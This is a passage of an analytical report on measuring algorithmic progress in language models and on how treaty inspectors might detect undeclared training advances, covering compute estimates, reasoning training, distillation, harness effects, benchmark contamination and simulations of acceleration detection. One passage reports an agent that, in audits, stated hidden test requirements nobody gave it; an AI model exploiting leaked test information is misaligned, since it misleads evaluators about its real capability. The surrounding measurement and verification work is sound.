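The usual figure of a threefold improvement each year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months. The figure is best treated as a historical estimate, because the data end before reasoning models arrived and the study does not cover post-training.

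The estimate is uncertain even as a description of past progress. With updated data, its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly untrue. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho describes the researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

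Ho also led the work on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which found a faster rate. An annual gain of 0.297 units and a k of 0.168 imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, though the factor ranges from 1 to 50 depending on the model family. Other methods gave factors of 10 and 20 on much the same data. In 2026, after reviewing the literature, Ho gave a best guess of 10, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He suggested that this personal judgement might vary from day to day.

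If training efficiency improved by a factor of 10 per year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms are, and suspects that better data explains much of the gain. A simpler comparison gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That difference corresponds to an efficiency gain of between 2 and 5 times a year.

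*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into one that appears lower still, at about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. However, Tadepalli mainly wants to know how quickly AI models are becoming cheaper to run, and gives priority to an estimate based on usage prices. Two of the other estimates concern pre-training compute and computer vision. The last counts only innovations that help equally at every scale, and comes to just 9 per cent a year. The pooled figure is useful for Tadepalli's purpose, but an inspector should not use it as the allowance for training efficiency.

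Scher argued for a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. He chose a series of capability levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the first model to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through those models shows how quickly the compute requirement fell. The weighted average across the levels is a factor of about 60 a year, and the median is 16. Scher's overall estimate was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

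| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed (factor) | Equivalent gain in units, if k is 0.168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 0.18 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The most capable models since 2023 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 | 0.39 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 0.47 to 0.69 |

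### Catching up is easier than leading

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is how far new methods raise the highest capability reachable with a given amount of compute. Scher measures catch-up progress, which is easier to observe because the old model and the one that later matched it with less compute both exist. Measuring frontier progress the same way would require knowing how well an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it.

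Catch-up should generally be faster. Developers who follow can generate training data with the stronger model, and they know from the start that the goal is achievable. They may also have read how the leader did it. Scher gives the example of two Alibaba models that came out about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about one-eleventh of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it. At that pace, the requirement would fall by a factor of almost 50 in a year. (The newer model also reasons at length before it answers, so it does more of its computing after training.)

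The range of 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window* is wide partly because it combines the two kinds of progress. Its lower end comes from the history of pre-training and its upper end from Scher's work on catch-up.

The catch-up rate is the fairer one for an inspector to allow most developers today, because they are trying to match models that already exist. If ordinary catch-up accounts for a factor of 16 a year, the company in the earlier example has a remaining multiplier of only 2.2, compared with 6 at the frontier rate. The frontier rate becomes appropriate once a declared model surpasses every model its developer could have learned from.

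### Choosing the reference models

When Scher's estimate appeared, a critic objected that it depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor efficiency. If such a model is the first to reach a capability level, the starting point for compute is very high, so the next model to reach that level seems to show large algorithmic progress.

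Scher replied by repeating the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. He had also removed frontier models one at a time and found that Llama 3.1 405B was not the most influential model at the capability level it affected. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but still thought the method unreliable, since the results at individual capability levels ranged from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 30,000. Their forecasts were close. Scher expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall by a factor of 20 over the following year, and the critic expected a factor of about 13.

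Scher's reply is a good defence of the median, but the problem the critic identified matters more for an inspector than for someone estimating a trend. In a trend estimate, other models can outweigh a few bad references, but a verdict on one developer might depend on a single comparison. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same capability level as Grok 3 about a week later, with an estimated tenth of the compute. An inspector whose only reference at that level was Grok 3 would have given Anthropic a multiplier of about 10, though nobody supposes the field made that much progress in a week.

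Developers differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute, even when no single model skews the comparison. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and related each model's score to its training compute, release period and developer. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. If small developers were the reference, almost every large company would appear to have a hidden advance.

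An inspector could instead compare a company's models with its own earlier ones. This removes the lasting differences between developers, and it would suit an agreement that required every developer to submit its existing models at the start. But it would never reveal an advantage the company already had. The best openly documented recipe is a better reference for finding methods that outsiders do not know about, though it also improves quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated progress at 6 times a year when it followed the most capable models and 9 times a year when it followed the most efficient ones.

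### How widely ordinary models scatter

Even models from the same company vary widely in how efficiently they turn compute into performance. Mertens and colleagues found that compute, release period and developer together explain only 53 per cent of the variation in the scores they studied. Among the ten main developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release period.

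If that spread is symmetrical, one model in ten is at least 6.4 times as efficient as is normal for its developer. An unexplained gain of 0.3 units, which corresponds to a multiplier of 6, would therefore not be unusual. These models may not all be false alarms, since some may owe their scores to real advances that their developers did not disclose. But Mertens and colleagues also suggest more mundane causes, including fine-tuning, specialisation and the unpredictability of training.

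The factor of 41 probably overstates the scatter an inspector would face, because it comes from a single benchmark. The equivalent figure on a test of difficult mathematics was 186, which suggests that some developers had trained particularly hard for mathematics. Averaging over dozens of benchmarks should remove much of this scatter, but not differences that affect every test.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. That figure mostly reflects how much compute the best models used. The training compute of the top scorer grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, which would outweigh almost any difference in method, so the figure does not show that large models follow the compute trend closely. When Mertens and colleagues divided the main developers' models into a smaller and a larger half, their equation explained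 68 per cent of the variation among the smaller models and 61 per cent among the larger ones.

The slope was also less than half as steep for the larger models. In log-odds, a scale that stretches out scores near 0 and 100 per cent, tenfold compute added 1.10 to performance for smaller models but only 0.47 for larger ones. An unexplained gain of 0.5 would imply a multiplier of 2.9 with the first slope and 12 with the second. Each half contained just 61 models, so the exact slopes are doubtful. Still, regulators care most about large models, and a small error in the score would distort the multiplier most for those models.

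Their estimate also suggests that shared progress was uneven. Public methods improved by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three periods, or about 3.5 times a year, but all of that improvement had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. The estimate then stayed flat until March 2025. The analysis left out reasoning models, and progress may have shifted to those. An inspector who added a steady yearly allowance for this progress would have been too strict at first and too lenient later.

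### Errors in the compute figures

Any error in the estimate of a reference model's compute changes the multiplier by the same factor. If the inspector believes a reference model used twice as much compute as it did, every developer compared with it will appear twice as efficient. A factor of two in compute corresponds to a difference of only 0.12 in capability units.

Companies with closed models often do not disclose the number of parameters or training tokens. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.AI, an independent website, and they describe these estimates as subject to substantial uncertainty. Their broad conclusions held when they removed these models, but an inspector who had to compare a declared model with one of them would still face that uncertainty.

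Compute estimates for open models can be wrong too. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about twenty times the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give. The usual formula gives the larger figure if one counts all 671 billion of the model's parameters, which probably explains the discrepancy, because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. An inspector using the larger figure would underestimate the model's compute efficiency by a factor of about twenty, and might have concluded that one of the most efficient models of its time was ordinary.

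Scher ran into errors in the other direction. In an early version of his analysis, he estimated algorithmic progress at 200-fold a year, partly because a database listed far too little compute for two models. His method picks out the most efficient model at each capability level, so it tends to select models with underestimated compute. The test for hidden advances would have the same weakness, because it also looks for models that seem unusually efficient. When the test flags a model, the first step should be to recalculate its compute.

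### One number for many abilities

A single capability score also leaves out differences in what models are good at. The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts results fairly well on benchmarks that many models have taken, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one for identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. An inspector who used mostly coding tests would find Anthropic more efficient than Google, and could reverse the result by adding more tests with images.

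Developers may also train with particular benchmarks in mind. The researchers found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies advertise than on ones they do not, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, it is equivalent to about a factor of 2 in compute. An inspector could avoid this effect by using tests that developers have no reason to prepare for.

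Averaging across tests can also conceal an advance. Suppose a company finds a training method that improves coding by 0.4 units and improves nothing else. On coding alone, the multiplier would be about 11. If coding makes up a quarter of the tests, the overall score rises by roughly 0.1 units and the multiplier is only 1.8, well within ordinary error. Inspectors should therefore calculate separate scores for major areas such as coding and mathematics, even though each will be noisier than the total because it rests on fewer tests.

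## Capability gains that do not show in the declared compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. On the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of 0.56 units. If both models had used the same training compute, that difference would correspond to a multiplier of exp(0.56/0.168), or about 28, using the average slope k of 0.168. Subtracting the 0.15 units explained by half a year of public progress lowers the multiplier to about 12.

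The true multiplier is probably higher than 12. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. The exact amounts are uncertain, but if GPT-5 used half as much, the multiplier would double to 24.

An inspector running the test in August 2025 would therefore have flagged GPT-5, although outsiders already knew the main reasons for its lead. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which adds little to declared training compute, and GPT-5 does a great deal of computing while it answers, which adds nothing.

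### Reasoning training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have used this method to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably started from. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent. On difficult competition mathematics, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so it would have raised an honest declaration by less than 10 per cent.

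Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts such gains into compute multipliers by fitting a curve to the scores of earlier GPT models and estimating how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimated multipliers range from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

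These multipliers combine the effects of better training and longer thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can help separate the two because it can answer with or without extended thinking. If it is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which is a guess, the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally. A tenfold total gain would then be the product of two gains of about 3.2 times each. This only partly separates the effects, because even with extended thinking off, the newer model writes two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Turning extended thinking on multiplies the output by another 10 to 20.

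A factor of 10 from reasoning would account for most of GPT-5's lead. Dividing the original 28 by 10 leaves 2.8, which half a year of other improvements would have to explain. Starting from 12 would count some of the gain from reasoning twice, because the yearly allowance comes from frontier models, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. If GPT-5 used half as much compute as GPT-4.5, the remainder would be 5.6. But the factor for reasoning could be anywhere from 1 to 100, so reasoning might explain none of the lead or more than all of it.

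OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025 that scores 2.51 at its highest setting, would be a better reference model for the inspector. GPT-5 leads it by 0.14 units. If both models used the same compute, that lead is a multiplier of 2.3, or 1.3 after accounting for four months of public progress. This comparison makes GPT-5 look fairly ordinary, but it is only an illustration because OpenAI has not published o3's training compute either.

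GPT-4.5 made a poor reference because OpenAI had not given it reasoning training. It was quite normal as a product of pre-training. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as expected for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. But GPT-4 scored 1.60, and adding ten times the compute and almost two years of public progress gives a predicted score of about 2.57. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, which gives it a multiplier of about one-seventeenth, so almost any up-to-date model would look remarkable in comparison.

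The arrival of reasoning models also sped up public progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that frontier models gained about 8 points a year on Epoch AI's own index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. An inspector who still allowed for only the earlier rate would have flagged much of the industry.

Reasoning training helps more in some subjects than in others. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and little on tests of creative writing or of identifying where a photograph was taken. The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. An inspector who sees a large residual in mathematics and programming but none in other subjects has some reason to suspect reasoning training, and should ask about it before looking for a new architecture.

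The compute used for reinforcement learning may not stay small. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 it was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that pace, a stage that began at a tenth of pre-training compute would match it in well under a year. The gains would then come with a visible increase in declared compute, if the declaration includes post-training. A correction based on o1, which gained a lot of capability from little additional compute, could be too generous to a developer that now uses half its training compute for reinforcement learning.

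### Other additions to a finished model

Developers had found cheap ways to improve finished models well before o1. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results and estimated how much extra training compute would be needed to match the improvement from each technique.

| Technique | Multiplier | Extra training compute | Cost of each answer |
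|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent program that plans, tests and retries | Over 10 on coding | None | 80 times |
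| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the figures are lower bounds, which Davidson and colleagues obtained by finding a small improved model that beat a larger ordinary one. For instance, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a trained checker solved more word problems than a 175-billion-parameter version without one, even though the larger version had used about 26 times as much training compute.

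Davidson and colleagues thought some of their multipliers were implausibly high. When they tried to calculate an exact value for the cleaned scientific text, they got 1,700 on one mathematics benchmark, and 1.2 million when the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. General pre-training is a very inefficient way to get better at one kind of mathematics, so the gain from any targeted method looks enormous when expressed as pre-training compute. The same method gave a multiplier of only about 5 on easier tests. If a residual appears on only one benchmark, the inspector should not report it as a multiplier for the whole model.

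### Learning from other models

When a model is trained by distillation, the declared compute usually includes the student model's training but leaves out the teacher's training and the compute used to generate the teacher's examples.

The student model's share of the compute can be tiny. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the data for distilling the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models at around 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass over that data takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. The draft agreement would allow over a hundred times as much for further training of an existing model.

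A student of that size scored 94.3 per cent on the MATH benchmark, close to DeepSeek-R1's 97.3, but 62.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 per cent on MATH but only 33.8 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI interprets these results as showing that distillation saves pre-training compute several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Its weak guess is that the saving over a broad range of tasks is several-fold, probably less than tenfold. Olmo 3, an open model, provides one upper bound, since it outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens and a recipe that included distillation.

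Distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling facts, so a model that does very well on mathematics but badly on obscure knowledge may have been distilled. Reasoning training leaves a similar pattern, and an inspector would need the training data to tell which method the developer used.

Under the draft agreement, a developer could distil an older model trained above the cap into a new one with 10^24 FLOP and show a large multiplier without inventing anything. But a student model rarely surpasses its teacher across the board, so distillation would be a much less convincing explanation if the new model were better than every possible teacher.

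Synthetic data, which is training material generated by models, often works in the same way. Microsoft had GPT-4o write much of the material for its phi-4 model, and Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. Adding that to the declared compute would divide the multiplier by only about 1.25. Phi-4 benefited more from the compute that OpenAI had already used to train GPT-4o.

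A model can also produce useful data without a stronger teacher. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a model wrote programming puzzles and tried to solve them, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the model trained on those that worked. This took about 0.04 per cent of the original training compute, yet the smallest model then outperformed an untreated one with 22 times its compute. In a related test, a small model trained on a larger one's solutions gained 14 percentage points when nobody checked them and 31 when the interpreter did, a difference that declared compute would not reveal.

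### Inference compute, tools and the harness

A developer can also improve a score without changing the model, most simply by letting it make more attempts. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose among them. A version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger version used about 100 times as much training compute, so a thousandfold increase in candidates improved the score more than a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute did.

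This has affected published records of progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that much of the recent improvement on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to use. It also finds that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. An inspector who set the same dollar budget every year would therefore give newer models more and more computation.

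Tools also help. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7 per cent with tools on a difficult test covering 100 fields, more than 3 points higher than without them, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*.

The program that connects a model to a test, called the harness, can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. Both scores came from the same model, so the training compute was identical.

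| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

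The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so they fit in the model's working memory.

In July 2026, OpenAI showed the effect of these features on an older model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

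Extra inference compute cannot explain the better score in either case, because the better score cost less. The table also shows that a setting such as "high effort" is a poor measure of computation. GPT-6 Astra's runs at maximum effort were the cheapest with either harness, perhaps because it needed fewer moves when it understood the game.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, confused the two harnesses when they compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The second figure came from the Standard harness, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent is still a huge improvement, but an inspector who made the same mistake would attribute the harness's contribution to training.

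OpenAI argues that tests should use its products' settings, since it trains its models to work with them. ARC Prize wants a common harness for comparisons between companies, and now reports results from both setups. An inspector has reason to use both too. The common harness is fairer to the reference models, but it could hide an advance in a model trained to rely on features the harness lacks.

### Training for the kind of test

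A model may score well because it has practised the type of question on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, measured how far this distorts comparisons at equal compute. They took 56 models and fitted their scores with this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy and C is its pre-training compute. Accuracy stays at r, the score from random guessing, until log C reaches c, and then rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is the average number of points by which newer models beat older ones with the same compute, so it is an average residual for a whole generation of models.

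θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and about 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An inspector could easily have attributed this to two years of better algorithms. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all the models, old and new, on the same practice material. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K, none of them taken from the tests themselves. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. After this training, θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

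The researchers also produced the gap on purpose by giving the practice material to only some of the older models. Those models pulled ahead by about as much as the newer ones had, and the lead disappeared again when the researchers trained all the models on the material. Memorised test questions do not explain the result well. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no advantage when the task was to complete a text, but they gained one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice.

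The models were small by today's standards, with at most 70 billion parameters, and they predated reasoning training. Still, the experiment offers a practical correction. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on three passes over the 200 million tokens of mathematics practice takes about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, a trivial amount for a treaty body. However, the inspector would need suitable practice material and permission to train the model. The correction would be incomplete if the developer trained the model on private practice data that nobody else can match.

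Contamination is a different problem, in which test questions get into the training data, and it can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a small model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5 per cent over six benchmarks. Another, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks, averaged 53.3 per cent. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average from 42.5 to 61.2 per cent, so contamination produced more than half of that gain with about one-ninetieth of the data.

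Contamination seems to be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in 23 per cent of one agent's attempts, audits caught it stating hidden test requirements that nobody had given it, which its predecessor had never done. The paper also reports that some pre-trained models could write out whole test questions with their answers. It proposes recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong. This would give an inspector a cautious minimum, since a model might have solved some of those questions without relying on the leak.

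Developers can check their training data for overlap with test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. An inspector with access to the training data could do the same. An inspector without access can most easily guard against contamination by using new, private questions, but a model trained on the same type of question will still do well on them.

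### What an evaluator can hold fixed

Evaluators can remove the differences that arise during testing if they retest the reference models themselves, since published scores come from too many different test setups. Every model should get the same prompts, the same number of solved examples and attempts, the same tools, and the same harness.

Evaluators should ideally set the inference budget in FLOP. Tokens are a better unit than dollars or effort settings, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. No single budget is fair to every model, but testing at several shows whether a model exceeds the capability predicted from its declared training compute at all of them or only at the larger ones.

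Switching extended thinking off, where the model allows it, gives a rough idea of how much of the gain came from training. In the case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half of it remained. An inspector with more access could ask for the model as it was at the end of pre-training and compare that with other pre-trained models, which would leave out reinforcement learning altogether. (It would not necessarily leave out practice for the tests. Some developers now mix question-and-answer material into pre-training, or choose their pre-training data according to benchmark results.)

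### Should post-training count as an advance?

All these corrections assume that the inspector wants to remove post-training gains, and people disagree about whether that makes sense. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats reinforcement learning as important but separate from progress in training efficiency, and counts distillation as an improvement in data. In the exchange over Scher's estimate of 60-fold yearly progress, MIRI's critic gave reasoning training, contamination and optimisation for benchmarks as reasons to think the figure was too high. On this view, post-training is a confounder, and an inspector who does not correct for it will mistake a shift toward post-training for a better way to train.

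The results on test practice give this view some support. After correcting for such practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer model families improved only modestly on what older ones had achieved with the same compute, so much of the apparent progress had come from preparing for the tests.

Scher asked the critic why reasoning training should count as a limitation. If a smaller model with reinforcement learning can do what previously took a larger model without it, then the same capability now takes less compute, which is the usual definition of algorithmic progress. If OpenAI had built o1 in secret under a research ban, a multiplier of about 9 on GPQA Diamond would have been the clearest outward sign of the most important new method in years, but an inspector who corrected for post-training would have discarded that evidence.

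People who want to limit dangerous capabilities have further reason to count post-training. Davidson and colleagues point out that it is cheap enough for many more organisations to attempt than pre-training, and that it can bring out abilities nobody saw when the model was first released. The draft agreement's research restrictions make no exception for methods that developers apply late in training.

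For enforcing such an agreement, the second view is more convincing when the gains come from reinforcement learning. It is much weaker when they come from practice on the test format or a more suitable harness, because neither requires the developer to have discovered anything. Distillation falls in between, since it spreads an existing capability to cheaper models but does little to extend the frontier.

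An inspector could extend the idea behind the test-practice experiment by giving the reference models the best post-training that the rules allow before comparing them with the declared model. Known methods would explain whatever part of the declared model's lead then disappeared, leaving only the rest to be explained. This would take far more compute than training on a few hundred million tokens of practice questions. For a reference model at the cap of 10^24 FLOP, reasoning training at a tenth of pre-training compute would take 10^23 FLOP, the most that the draft agreement would allow for further training of an existing model.

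## Simulated detection, false alarms and missed advances

An inspector who relies on this test needs to know how often it would flag an honest developer and how often it would miss a real advance. Nobody can count these errors in the historical record because nobody knows which developers had hidden methods. They can be counted in a simulation, where the experimenter decides when the change happens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a simulation, but of detecting a general speed-up in AI progress rather than one developer's hidden advance.

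### Simulating a sudden acceleration

The researchers first simulate a set of models, for example 600 that appear at random dates between 2020 and 2030, with capability rising by 0.35 units a year. At a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, this rate increases by a chosen factor, such as two. They add random noise to each model's capability, for example with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. They also simulate 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty keeps rising at the original rate.

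The simulation then calculates each model's score on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discards scores below 5 or above 95 per cent. The analysis uses only the remaining scores, as it would with real models. It estimates every model's capability, focuses on the frontier models, and fits one straight line before a breakpoint and another after it, with the breakpoint's date estimated as part of the fit. If the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set ratio, the researchers count an acceleration as detected.

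With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled rate of progress within 2 to 3 months, provided that all models sped up. Noise made the biggest difference. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection 4.1 times slower on average. Detection was 27 per cent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, perhaps because models that improve eight times as fast soon outgrow the benchmarks. (The paper's appendix lists slightly different settings from its main text, so it is unclear exactly which runs produced these figures.)

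The researchers also ran the method on data with no acceleration. It still reported one in 38 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the period observed. This is probably because the procedure always puts a break somewhere, and a few late models that score high by chance can make the line after it steep. The false alarms also make the speed of detection less impressive, since the method will sometimes report a real acceleration early by luck. The researchers recommend the method only for monitoring, alongside other evidence.

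### The break of April 2024

On real data, the method found a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. The researchers had set the threshold at 2, so this did not count as a detection. When they included older and sparser data, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeats the exercise on a later version of the index. It tests 5,000 possible dates for the break, selects 8 April 2024, and finds that progress was 1.85 times as fast afterwards. Refitting the lines to resampled data gave a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for that ratio and placed the break between March 2023 and August 2024. The data cover four years but contain only 17 record-setting models, about one every three months. An analyst trying to detect an acceleration within three months would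 usually have had only one new record to analyse.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tests whether two trend lines describe METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete better than one. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the post uses a criterion that penalises extra parameters. It also repeats the comparison thousands of times with a random fifth of the points removed. The break between the two lines holds up well, though the post acknowledges that METR's methodology might have produced it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* similarly argues that a shared measurement problem could explain the 2024 break in both METR's series and Epoch AI's index, so the two may not confirm each other.

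Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a harder test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicts later results. Three of four capability measures show an acceleration, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit them best. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, shows no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming.

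The acceleration was therefore probably real, at least in those subjects, and the original rule narrowly missed it. A threshold of 1.9 would have detected it but would also have produced even more false alarms.

### One developer instead of the whole field

The simulation does not include training compute or separate developers, so the break it tests for could come from more chips or better methods, at one company or many. It could even appear when no company has sped up, if one that always improved quickly overtakes its slower rivals. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

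A hidden method would also leave a different pattern, in which one developer's residual jumps and stays at the new level while the slope of progress stays the same, unless the method's benefit grows with scale. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses a jump of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic attributed the jump partly to a research advance. It said it could not substantiate this publicly because the details were sensitive, though it told outside reviewers more. The post describes extra training compute as another likely factor. Outsiders could not tell how much each contributed.

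In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic that came closer to testing a single developer. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

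The study needed about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including training compute, as well as staff interviews and results from unreleased models, which affected the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published estimate was 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer models. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. Even with inside access, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3, partly because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

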